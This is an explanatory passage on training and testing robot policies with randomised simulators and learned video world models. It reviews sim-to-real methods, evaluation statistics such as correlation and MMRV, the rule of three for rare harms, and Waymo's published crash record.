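In domain randomisation, the engineer picks a range, rather than a single value, for each uncertain parameter, such as friction, mass or lighting. Each simulated copy of the robot gets its own values, sampled from these ranges, and training looks for one policy with the highest average reward across all the copies. A walking policy that works on a thousand slightly different simulated floors is more likely to work on a real floor, even if the real floor matches none of them.

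Training in randomised copies of a simulator works best when the copies vary a lot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compared walking policies trained in 128 and in 8,192 randomised copies. The two did about equally well in simulation. On a real Unitree Go1 robot dog, the policy trained in 8,192 copies walked well with no further training, while the other was less stable and earned much less reward. Simulation scores therefore didn't show which policy would transfer.

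As with a CMDP's budget, however, an average can hide a dangerous case. Suppose half the simulated floors are dry and half are wet, and the policy incurs a cost of 2 on dry floors and 16 on wet ones. The average of 9 is within a limit of 10, but the policy breaks the limit on a real wet floor. Randomisation also covers only the effects the engineer thought to vary. Random pushes might stand in for wind, since both knock the robot off course, but varying the friction will never make a drawstring catch on a lamp.

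### Avoiding places where simulators disagree

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add pessimism to domain randomisation. Their starting point is a relative of the simulation lemma that measures how far apart the predictions are. Total variation ignores distance, so a simulator that always puts a sleeve a tenth of a millimetre from its real position can have the worst possible ε of 1, even if the error makes no difference to the fold. In their version,

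real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average distance between simulated and real next states

where L limits how quickly the expected future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. Nobody can compute the last term without real data, so SPiDR replaces it with an estimate:

1. The policy chooses an action in one randomised simulator.
2. The program tries the same action from the same state in several others, and measures the variance v of the predicted next states.
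3. It adds λv to the cost of that step, where λ sets the degree of caution.
4. Training maximises reward while keeping the total of these increased costs within the original limit.

When a car turns slowly, simulators with different tyre grip predict nearly the same path, so the penalty is close to zero. In a fast turn, some predict a skid and others don't, so the penalty is large and the policy learns to slow down. Eight simulators per step were enough in the tests and added little training time. SOOPER's pessimistic cost uses the same idea, but with disagreement between learned networks.

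The hardware tests used a small race car and a Go1, with no training on either. SPiDR's policies stayed within the safety limits on both. Policies from ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin in reality. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while an earlier cautious method with its default settings fell in 88% of its trials. SPiDR's caution reduced reward only slightly, and on the car it helped, because the ordinary policy drove too fast and overshot its target.

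The guarantee assumes that reality is close to the family of simulators. The proof by As, Qu and colleagues shows that a multiple of v covers the error only after adding a term for how far reality lies from that family, and this distance can't be determined from v. SPiDR can therefore handle uncertain parameters well but, like SOOPER, it offers no protection against anything missing from all its models, such as the drawstring.

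### Learning safe movements first and the task later

A simulator can also be useful without containing the task. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) uses a crude simulator only to learn a set of safe movements, and the robot then learns the task in the real world. The method was tested on a two-armed robot on wheels, which had to wipe marks off a whiteboard, with and without an obstacle in the way, and clear a table in two ways, one of which was sweeping rubbish into a bag it held.

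Each simulated scene took under 20 minutes to build and contained no marker ink. In it, a network called a decoder learned to turn a short code into a sequence of movements. Each part z of the code was meant to control one feature of the scene, such as the position of the robot's base or its contact with the table. For each part, the reward was roughly

I(its own feature; z) − λ × I(all other features; z)

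where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ is small, for instance 0.1. The decoder also lost reward for collisions, excessive force, and large or sudden movements.

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín then held the decoder fixed and moved to the real robot. A second network learned by trial and error to choose a code based on camera images, with 50 minutes of practice per task. The table shows the combined results for the four tasks, each tested ten times.

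| Method | Successes in 40 attempts | Safety violations during real training |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| Training in simulation, then fine-tuning on the robot | 9 | 130 |
| Training in simulation only | 8 | No real training |
| Learning from scratch on the robot (SERL) | 0 | 45 |

A carefully tuned simulator might have improved the results in the two middle rows. Still, fine-tuning caused 26 times as many violations with the same amount of real practice.

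SLAC handles omitted effects better than the other remedies for learning the task, because the robot learns how ink comes off a board by wiping a real one. But its safety comes entirely from the simulator. The decoder stays fixed during real practice, so it can't learn there to avoid a hazard the simulator left out, such as a hot stove. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín suggest that finer tasks may need a decoder that keeps learning.

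### How to continue training on the real robot

Fine-tuning did so badly in that comparison partly because moving from simulator to reality can make a robot lose what it has learned. In a paper published in February 2026, As, Tirumala and colleagues studied this problem in more than 100 real training runs. They used a robot arm that lifts a cube, a Go1 that follows joystick commands, and a small race car that has to park quickly.

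The learning algorithm has two parts. A critic predicts the total reward that will follow each action, and an actor, which is the policy, shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly. After training in simulation, the critic's ratings are wrong for the real robot. The actor moves towards an overrated action, the robot reaches states that the critic knows even less about, and the next ratings are worse. Three common defaults made this more likely:

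- **Learning only from new real data.** Training was faster and more stable when half of each batch first came from the simulator's records, with that share falling to zero over five episodes. Data from earlier real runs also helped.
- **Changing the policy from the first episode.** When no old data were available, it helped to run the unchanged policy for a few episodes first. Without this, the robot dog and the car lost a lot of performance, although the arm learned anyway.
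- **Updating the actor as often as the critic.** With this default, none of the three robots improved. Updating the actor once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps, made learning stable on all of them.

For example, if each update removes a tenth of the critic's remaining error, 90% of the original error is left after one update but only 12% after 20. The actor then learns from much more accurate estimates.

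With these changes, the arm went from often failing to grasp the cube to almost never failing after about ten minutes of training, including resets. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 attempts. Each setting had only three repeats, but the effect of slower actor updates appeared on three very different machines, so it is probably not specific to one robot. The recipe makes learning stable but not safe. People still had to reset the robots and keep them out of dangerous situations.

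### Practising inside a model learned from reality

Engineers can also build the simulator from real experience. A world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict what the robot will observe next, given its actions. The robot then practises inside this model. DayDreamer (2022) was an early system of this kind for physical robots and needed no hand-built simulator. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) argues that the type of network DayDreamer used often has trouble representing complicated scenes accurately.

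Their own method uses a much larger video model to make predictions and a small, fast one to compute how to improve the policy. They trained the video model on hours of unstructured play by the real robot, then trained each policy from scratch entirely inside it. In ten real trials per task, an arm pushed a T-shaped block into place nine times, a robot dog pushed a cube into a goal nine times, and a humanoid lifted a box by its soft handle eight times. When the small model also made the predictions, all three robots failed every trial. With behaviour cloning, the humanoid lifted the box seven times out of ten, so the world model's advantage on that task could easily be chance.

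World models make mistakes that a physics program would not, and policies learn to exploit these too. In early versions of the box task, the policy learned that moving the hand into a lifting pose made the box jump into its grasp. In another case, the hand pulled the box closer without touching it. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot and retrained the model on recordings of what happened. They needed seven rounds and 4.4 hours of extra data, on top of 16.5 hours of play. They describe their method as a safe substitute for training on real robots, but the repairs depended on running policies already known to rely on false physics, which is acceptable with a cardboard box but much less so with a pan of hot oil.

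*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar fault in a simulated task, where the model predicted that a cube would stick to the arm after a missed grasp. Retraining on the failures raised success on the harder version of the task from 67% to 85% with one model and from 83% to 89% with another. The paper does not establish when such faults will return.

Shorter predictions also help. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts many of its imagined attempts just before a critical moment, such as a grasp that the current policy often misses. The simulation lemma explains the benefit. Its bound grows roughly with the square of the prediction's length over short stretches, so predictions a fifth as long have a bound about 25 times smaller. *WoVR* also retrains the world model once the policy has changed. It raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5% on a standard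 set of simulated tasks, starting from one demonstration of each. Ordinary RL with the same number of attempts outside the world model reached 44.6%.

A world model learns only from its recordings, and most robot recordings show successful demonstrations. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, found that predictions fail when a grasp is slightly off and the object tilts or slips. They trained a world model on simulated failures, and its predictions improved on videos of real failures too. As in *SafeMimic*, an imperfect simulator was useful as a source of failures. Even if the predicted video is accurate, a policy trained with it would still need testing on a robot.

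### Which skills transfer

Walking transfers best from simulation to real robots. The Go1 policy trained on 8,192 simulated copies of the robot worked so well that As, Tirumala and colleagues had to restrict the speeds used in simulation to leave the real robot something to learn. Aljalbout and colleagues report that drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions in races. Walking and drone racing depend mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can measure, whereas handling an object also changes the robot's surroundings.

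The race car is a partial exception. It has a rigid body and touches only the floor, but its simulator-trained policy often overshot the parking spot because the simulator modelled tyre sliding inaccurately. Contact matters even more in grasping. On the real table, the simulator-trained arm could find and approach the cube but often failed to lift it.

Tasks that depend on soft or flowing materials transfer worst from simulation to real robots. In the SLAC tests, policies trained only in simulation succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts at wiping a whiteboard. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín list sponges, marker traces and poured water among the things that are still extremely hard to simulate accurately. The strongest results with cloth come from robots that learned from real garments, such as Physical Intelligence's, while *ClothDojo*'s simulator-trained policies have not yet folded a real shirt.

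People are even harder to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent them as simple agents with preset movements, and that a policy may exploit these false assumptions. If the simulated child always steps back when the robot's arm approaches, the robot can learn that it never needs to stop.

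## Can a learned video model replace real trials when robots are tested?

A policy trained in a simulator tends to learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, whereas a test only runs a finished policy and records the result. A world model that is too inaccurate for training might therefore still be accurate enough for testing. Testing in a world model is attractive because it is faster than running real trials. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of one robot policy, OpenVLA, needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real trials, and a new version of a policy needs new trials.

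### How a test inside generated video works

The procedure is a loop:

1. An engineer gives the policy a real image of the starting scene and an instruction, such as "fold the towel".
2. The policy chooses an action or a short sequence of actions.
3. The world model generates the images that the robot's cameras would record as a result.
4. The policy receives these images and chooses again, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the task ends or time runs out.
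5. A person watches the finished video and decides whether the robot succeeded. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can do this instead.

Some studies use replay instead of the loop. They feed the world model the actions a robot took in an earlier trial and compare the generated ending with the recorded one. Replay is a good check on the world model, but the policy never reacts to a generated image. The actions also come from a trial that has already happened, so replay doesn't remove the need to run it.

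As in other simulators, errors build up over a long run. Ma and colleagues examined 40 seconds of footage from several general-purpose video models. The footage was often plausible at first, but later the viewpoint drifted and objects turned into other objects. A convincing short clip is therefore poor evidence that a model can support a whole test.

Visual stability can also be misleading, since a video in which nothing moves is perfectly stable but useless as a test. Ma and colleagues had people rate how well generated runs matched the outcomes of real ones, using 324,000 short segments chained into complete attempts. Two automatic scores for visual stability correlated negatively with these ratings (−0.45 and −0.42).

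The model that judges the videos also makes mistakes. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) tested their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 recordings of real robots. It labelled all 24 successes correctly but also labelled six of the 24 failures as successes. Ma and colleagues trained a smaller model as a judge, and its scores on a four-level scale matched those of human raters for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos.

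### Correlation and rank violations

Researchers usually summarise the results with two numbers. Let xᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and yᵢ the rate in the generated videos, with averages x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

It equals 1 if the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) all lie on one rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

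The second number, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures how serious the ranking errors are. Each policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the video test puts in the wrong order relative to it. MMRV is the average of these violations over all policies, so 0 means that the whole ranking is right.

Here are four invented policies and two invented video tests:

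| Policy | Real success rate | First video test | Second video test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| D | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Correlation with real rates | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.10 |

In the first test the videos are perfect, but the judge marks a quarter of all failures as successes, as Claude did in the check above. Policy A really succeeds 20% of the time, and counting a quarter of its failures as successes raises its predicted rate to 40%. The test ranks the policies perfectly but overstates every policy's success rate, most of all for the worst policy. Neither measure detects this error, which shows up only in the differences between the predicted and real rates.

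The second test swaps C and D. Each has a violation of 0.2 and the other two have none, so MMRV is 0.1. The correlation is still fairly high at 0.8, but an engineer who trusted this test would deploy the wrong policy.

### Evidence that the rankings can be right

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) introduced the method later known as WorldGym in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They trained a single world model on recordings of many robots and used GPT-4o to judge whether policies succeeded in the generated videos. They compared the resulting success rates with those from LIBERO, a conventional simulator, so this part of the study provides no direct evidence about real robots. The video tests ranked the policies in the same order as LIBERO, but they understated success for actions like those in the training data and overstated it for unfamiliar ones. This error could favour a new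 policy over the old one whose recordings trained the model.

Scardecchia and Yang later tested the WorldGym procedure against published success rates from real robots. They ran three policies in a closed loop on 17 tasks, with ten starting images per task. At the normal quality setting, the correlation with the real success rates across the 51 combinations of policy and task was between 0.49 and 0.62 for five versions of the world model, and it reached 0.69 after longer training. These correlations show some agreement, but far too little for the world model to replace real trials.

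*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) got a better result with real robots by changing the training data. A vision-language model suggested tasks from images of the table, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a robot arm tried them for up to eight hours at a time without supervision. When an object drifted towards the edge of the arm's reach, the system made the arm bring it back. The resulting 30 hours of play included many missed grasps, slips and collisions, which human demonstrations mostly lack.

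They then tested 18 policies that moved toys, stacked blocks or folded a towel. Each policy had 20 real trials and 50 closed-loop trials in the world model, and the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.88. The world model also gave a broadly correct picture of how the policies failed. World models trained on human demonstrations did worse, most often because they generated a success where the real robot had failed.

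This is the strongest of the favourable results, because the policies reacted to generated images and their results were compared with those from a real robot. The real success rates are rough, since each comes from only 20 trials. The method also relied on the robot's play, which was exploration on a real system with simple limits on the arm's joints and workspace, so it suits tasks with harmless objects such as towels and toy bears better than dangerous ones.

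Tu, Wang and colleagues report the highest correlation in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026). They wanted a world model that could predict failures without a large collection of recorded ones. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for instance by making the gripper reopen after it had grasped a cup, and had the model generate several videos of what might follow. Because nobody had filmed these altered attempts, two automatic scorers rated whether each video followed the actions and whether it was physically plausible. Further training then favoured the videos with higher ratings. Before this training, the model's videos could show the released cup hanging in the air, but afterwards they showed it falling.

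The test used real robots and six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations. The correlation was 0.983, the average error in a policy's success rate was 2.4 percentage points, and MMRV was 0.002. MMRV was above zero only because two policies tied in the video test, while on the real robots one succeeded in one more of the 90 sessions than the other (1/90, averaged over six policies, is about 0.002).

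However, Tu and colleagues replayed the actions from each session in the world model, so the result shows that the model and its judge, GPT-5, can determine how a known sequence of movements ended. The movements themselves may contain clues to the outcome, since a robot that misses an object often reaches for it again. The 540 evaluations don't test how a policy would act when given slightly wrong generated images.

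### Successes that never happened

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a world model trained on them may generate video of an object rising with the gripper even when the gripper has missed it.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted these errors. They took 240 runs by four policies in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, and replayed them in their own world model and in an earlier one, Ctrl-World. People who didn't know which model had produced each video judged the outcomes.

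| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the simulator's success rates | 0.860 | 0.964 |
| Failures that became successes (out of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes that became failures (out of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Total successes in the videos (96 in the simulator) | 109 | 97 |

Ctrl-World predicted success for 18% of the runs that failed but still had a correlation of 0.86. DreamTrue's total of 97 successes is almost exactly right even though 23 of its 240 verdicts were wrong, because its false successes and false failures nearly cancelled out. A model with an accurate success rate can still be wrong about a particular run, which matters to an engineer who wants to know why a robot dropped something.

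DreamTrue improved for much the same reason as Tu and colleagues' model. Li and colleagues altered recorded movements, generated videos of the results, and trained DreamTrue to avoid visible errors, such as a scanner that moves without support. In 160 test scenes with altered movements, the share of videos with a faulty interaction fell from 48% to 6%. Li and colleagues warn that their approach works only with images, so when something blocks the camera's view, a video can look right but be physically wrong.

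### The same model at a cheaper setting

Many video models start from random noise and remove it in steps, and using fewer steps reduces the computation a test needs. Scardecchia and Yang tried two steps instead of ten. For the three more conventional world models, the correlation with results on real robots fell from about 0.5 to between 0.15 and 0.21. With two steps, the policy Octo also did better than the policy OpenVLA in these models, although OpenVLA did better on real robots.

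Within each policy, the correlation across tasks changed much less. The models' scores still separated easy tasks from hard ones about as well as before, but they no longer ranked the policies correctly, which was the purpose of the test. Two other world models still ranked the policies correctly with two steps. Their image representations had been trained further to make changes over time easier to predict. So a world model that has passed a check at one setting needs another check when somebody speeds it up.

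### Small changes that make a policy fail

A robot may pick up a bottle reliably at one angle and never at another. Engineers need to find these limits before customers use the robot. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models could reproduce these limits in a closed loop.

They did this part of the work in simulators, where they could change an object's position, angle or size separately. They looked for pairs of neighbouring conditions where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, and kept 60 from RoboTwin. Then they ran the same policies under the same conditions in each world model.

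In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model underestimated how much the success rate changed. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that the policy would do better at the new angle, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

The 95.2% figure is partly a result of Zhang and colleagues choosing pairs with large changes, since no prediction can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. The figure could be very different for small changes. But the errors were too large for this selection to explain. The predicted change was off by an average of 46 to 72 points, depending on the model and the type of change, while a second run of the simulator differed from the first by 2 points or less. Even the best model for each type of change got the direction right in only 59% to 76% of cases.

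The world models also showed failures at the wrong step of a task. One policy had to arrange three blocks by size, and in the simulator 66% of its runs failed at grasping the small block and 16% at placing it. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on the video would have tried to improve the robot's placing, although grasping caused more of the failures in the simulator.

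### Why the studies disagree

The best of the seven models in Zhang and colleagues' RoboTwin tests had a success-rate correlation of only 0.60, compared with 0.94 for a second run of the simulator. The studies calculated their figures differently, which helps explain the gap between this result and the correlations of 0.96 and 0.98. Ctrl-World was tested in two of the studies, both with RoboTwin as the reference. Its correlation was 0.86 in Li and colleagues' test and 0.17 in the other.

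Li and colleagues replayed recorded actions, whereas the policies in WorldFailBench had to react to generated images. Li and colleagues also calculated one correlation across different tasks, difficulty settings and policies, so a model could score well partly by reproducing differences in difficulty between tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed this advantage by calculating the correlation among five policies within each task and then averaging over tasks. The tasks and policies also differed between the studies, so the gap has no single explanation. Zhang and colleagues' test is closer to the situation of an engineer who must choose between policies for one job.

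The correlation between predicted and real success rates also depends on how much the real rates vary across policies. Suppose a video test gets each success rate wrong by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the real rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 25/√(25² + 5²), or 0.98. If the candidates are recent versions of one policy and their real rates have a standard deviation of only about 3 points, the correlation will be about 0.51, and the test will be much less useful for choosing between them even though its error is the same.

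### Rare harm, new objects and unfamiliar policies

A success rate doesn't separate harmless failures from harmful ones. A correlation between success rates therefore says little about harm, however high it is.

Counting accidents in the videos doesn't solve the problem. Like a simulator without drawstrings, a world model trained on recordings without injuries may never generate one, or may generate them at the wrong times. Suppose a robot pinches a finger once in 10,000 folds. If the model generated a false injury once in every 1,000 folds, there would be ten false injuries for each real one. Engineers could adjust the rate by changing the training data, but they would need real accident figures to know which rate was right.

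The judge may also miss an accident. In Scardecchia and Yang's tests, it received three frames of each run, from the beginning, middle and end. Three frames are usually enough to tell whether a vegetable ended up in the sink, but not whether the arm struck somebody's hand on the way. Video also doesn't record force, so the judge can't use it to confirm that a gripper stayed below a limit of 20 newtons.

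PlayWorld's correlation of 0.88 came from objects that the robot had already played with, so it may not hold for new ones. Yin and colleagues found that predictions for unfamiliar fruit and blocks improved as the training data included a wider range of objects. But they judged those predictions by how closely the generated images resembled real ones, and a video can match the real one in nearly every pixel and still show the gripper holding a cup that it missed in the real trial.

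The evidence is mixed for unfamiliar policies. All of PlayWorld's play data came from one policy, and the model still predicted the performance of 18 others fairly well, but those policies used the same robot and the same few objects. Quevedo and colleagues found that their model overstated success for unfamiliar actions. Testing many policies and keeping the highest scorer makes the overstatement worse because, like training in the model, it favours policies whose success the model overstates.

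### Choosing which real trials to run

A defender of these models can accept all this and still argue that they can be useful without replacing real trials, by helping engineers decide which trials to run. Quevedo and colleagues propose using the world model as a sanity check before running a policy on a robot.

A mediocre world model can still save a lot of work by helping engineers choose which real trials to run. Suppose a laundry robot may meet 1,000 arrangements of a garment and fails on 50 of them, and the engineers can run only 100 real trials. If they choose arrangements at random, they will find about five failures. Now suppose a world model flags 100 arrangements as likely failures, but the robot fails on only 25 of them. The model has missed half of the failures and raised 75 false alarms, but engineers who test the flagged arrangements will find 25 failures instead of about five,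 and the trials will reveal the false alarms.

There is some evidence that predicted failures deserve attention. In the DreamTrue test, 132 of the 143 runs that ended in failure in the videos had also failed in the simulator. This share would be lower for a reliable policy, because 60% of all the runs in the test failed. The test also replayed recorded actions, which made the result better. But for the bottle, only two of the seven world models would have led an engineer to choose the right one of the two angles to try on a robot.

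Tu and colleagues came closer to testing whether a world model's predictions can guide a choice. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy proposed four possible sequences of movements at each step, their world model predicted the result of each, and another model picked the most promising. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. This small gain shows that the predictions contained some useful information, but choosing a movement is different from choosing which trial to run.

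Researchers could test this directly by giving two teams the same number of real trials and counting how many different failures each team finds. One team would choose its trials with a world model and the other at random. The correlations above measure agreement with trials that researchers had run anyway, so they don't show which team would find more failures.

Even if the first team won, it would be unwise to let the world model choose every trial. In the laundry example, the 25 failures that the model missed would get no trials. If the engineers kept 20 of their 100 trials for arrangements picked at random, they would find about five fewer of the failures that the model can predict. But only those 20 trials could reveal something the model leaves out, such as the drawstring that catches on a lamp.

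## How much real-world testing does it take to show that a system is safe?

However engineers choose their real trials, a small number of them leaves the true success rate uncertain. The PlayWorld study tested each policy in 20 real trials. If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20, its observed success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were at either end of that range, a result at least this far from it would occur in only about one in 40 such 20-trial tests. With 1,800 successes in 2,000 trials, the interval would narrow to between 89% and 91%.

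### Three million clean trials

For serious harms, testers hope to see no failures at all. Suppose a robot folds n shirts without injuring anyone, and every fold carries the same unknown chance p of an injury. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any p that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

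p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without an injury, the upper limit on its injury rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the home robot Memo injured nobody while handling its 1,860 garments, that limit would be about one in 620. To claim a rate below one in a million, its makers would need 3 million folds without an injury, which would take nearly six years at one fold a minute, nonstop. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million folds.

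A good robot can also fail this test by bad luck. A robot that injures somebody an average of once per million folds has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million folds without an injury, and even a robot ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a death, then n miles without a death give a confidence of

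C = 1 − Rⁿ

With C = 95%, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that no one dies. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that they were safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. They recommended additional kinds of testing, pilot projects, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

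The calculation assumes that the miles are independent and that the software and driving conditions stay the same. Independence is doubtful because every car in a fleet may run the same program, so one power cut could disrupt hundreds of them on the same evening.

Software also changes too quickly for any one version to accumulate enough miles. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. Its total three months later was 271.3 million, which implies about 4 million miles a week. Even at that pace, one version of the software would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo updates its software much more often. Miles driven on older versions still provide some evidence, since most of the program carries over, but there is no formula for calculating how much.

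Conditions change whenever a company expands. Waymo's five cities get hardly any snow, so its record there provides little evidence about driving in snow.

### How a driverless car gets its first miles

Most developers start testing with a trained driver ready to take over. After a takeover, engineers try to work out what the car would have done by itself. The driver makes testing safer, but the crash record then reflects the car and driver together. Drivers can also miss a danger, as in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a test driver at the wheel.

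In shadow mode, a new program receives live sensor data while a person or an older program drives. The new program can't control the car, but a computer records what it would have done. Engineers can count and study the cases where it would have acted differently from the actual driver. This adds almost no risk, so a company can do it for millions of miles.

Shadow mode can't show how the world would have responded to the new program's actions. Suppose the program would have pulled out in front of a van, but the human driver waited. Engineers learn that the two disagreed, but not whether the van would have slowed down. The program also never has to deal with the results of its own decisions, because each new camera image depends on what the human did. Its steering could be slightly wrong every second, enough to take the car gradually out of its lane and into the kerb, but this would never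 happen in the test because the human keeps the car in the middle.

Engineers can go further by turning a recorded drive into a simulation and letting the new program steer. In the simplest version, everyone else repeats their recorded movements. If the new program brakes earlier than the real car did, a recorded lorry behind it may drive through the simulated car. Replaying recorded conversations to a new language model has a similar weakness, because the person's replies were written to the old model. Simulated drivers that react would solve the lorry problem, but the result would then depend on how well they imitate real drivers.

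To study fatal crashes without waiting for new ones, Waymo's researchers reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is encouraging evidence that the software can avoid crashes caused by human mistakes, but the simulations don't cover crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

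Companies also gradually widen the areas and conditions in which their cars may drive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) traces the expansion of Waymo's public service from Phoenix in 2020 to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Starting small limits the harm from frequent faults, but a rare fault may not appear until the fleet is large.

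### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Importance weighting is a way to use old records without guessing how the world would have responded. It relies on recorded runs in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done. Each run gets a weight:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the chance that a policy takes action a in situation s, and T is the number of steps. Multiplying each recorded run's total reward by its w and averaging over all the runs gives an estimate of the new policy's expected reward, J(π_new).

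Suppose the old policy brakes at half of all amber lights and the new one always brakes. For a single light, the runs in which the old policy braked count twice and the others count zero. The weights don't include the probability of what happens after an action, because in a given situation that probability is the same under both policies. So the method needs no simulator, and its estimate is correct on average.

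Over many steps, however, the weights multiply. If the old policy takes the new policy's action half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one recorded run in a million will match throughout, and that run will have a weight of 2²⁰, or about one million. With 10,000 runs, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, and if one run does match, the estimate will be about 100 times too high.

When the two policies are similar, the problem still appears, but it takes more steps. If they agree 95% of the time, a run in which they agree at every step has a weight of 2.8 after 20 steps and about 28,500 after 200. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 200 steps in 20 seconds.

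If the old policy never takes the new one's action, no recorded run matches and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. This is common with machines that always choose the same action in the same situation. Engineers can cap large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased, or fill in the missing outcomes with a learned model, which brings back the errors of a simulator. Importance weighting works best for single decisions, such as which of two standard replies an email agent should send, when the old policy has often tried both.

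### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the most evidence of any driverless-car company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had on ordinary streets with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

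| Outcome | Waymo: crashes per million miles | Human drivers: crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports required by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on it.

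Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods from its peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data. It gives no separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. At the national rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

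The main independent check is a study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They read descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. In 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

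The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 3% more in Austin, where it had only two crashes in about half a million miles. Like 18 successes in 20 trials, two crashes are too little data to estimate the true rate precisely.

The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's figure is 6.71 because the company gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and added unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than people in one comparison and 90% fewer in the other, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

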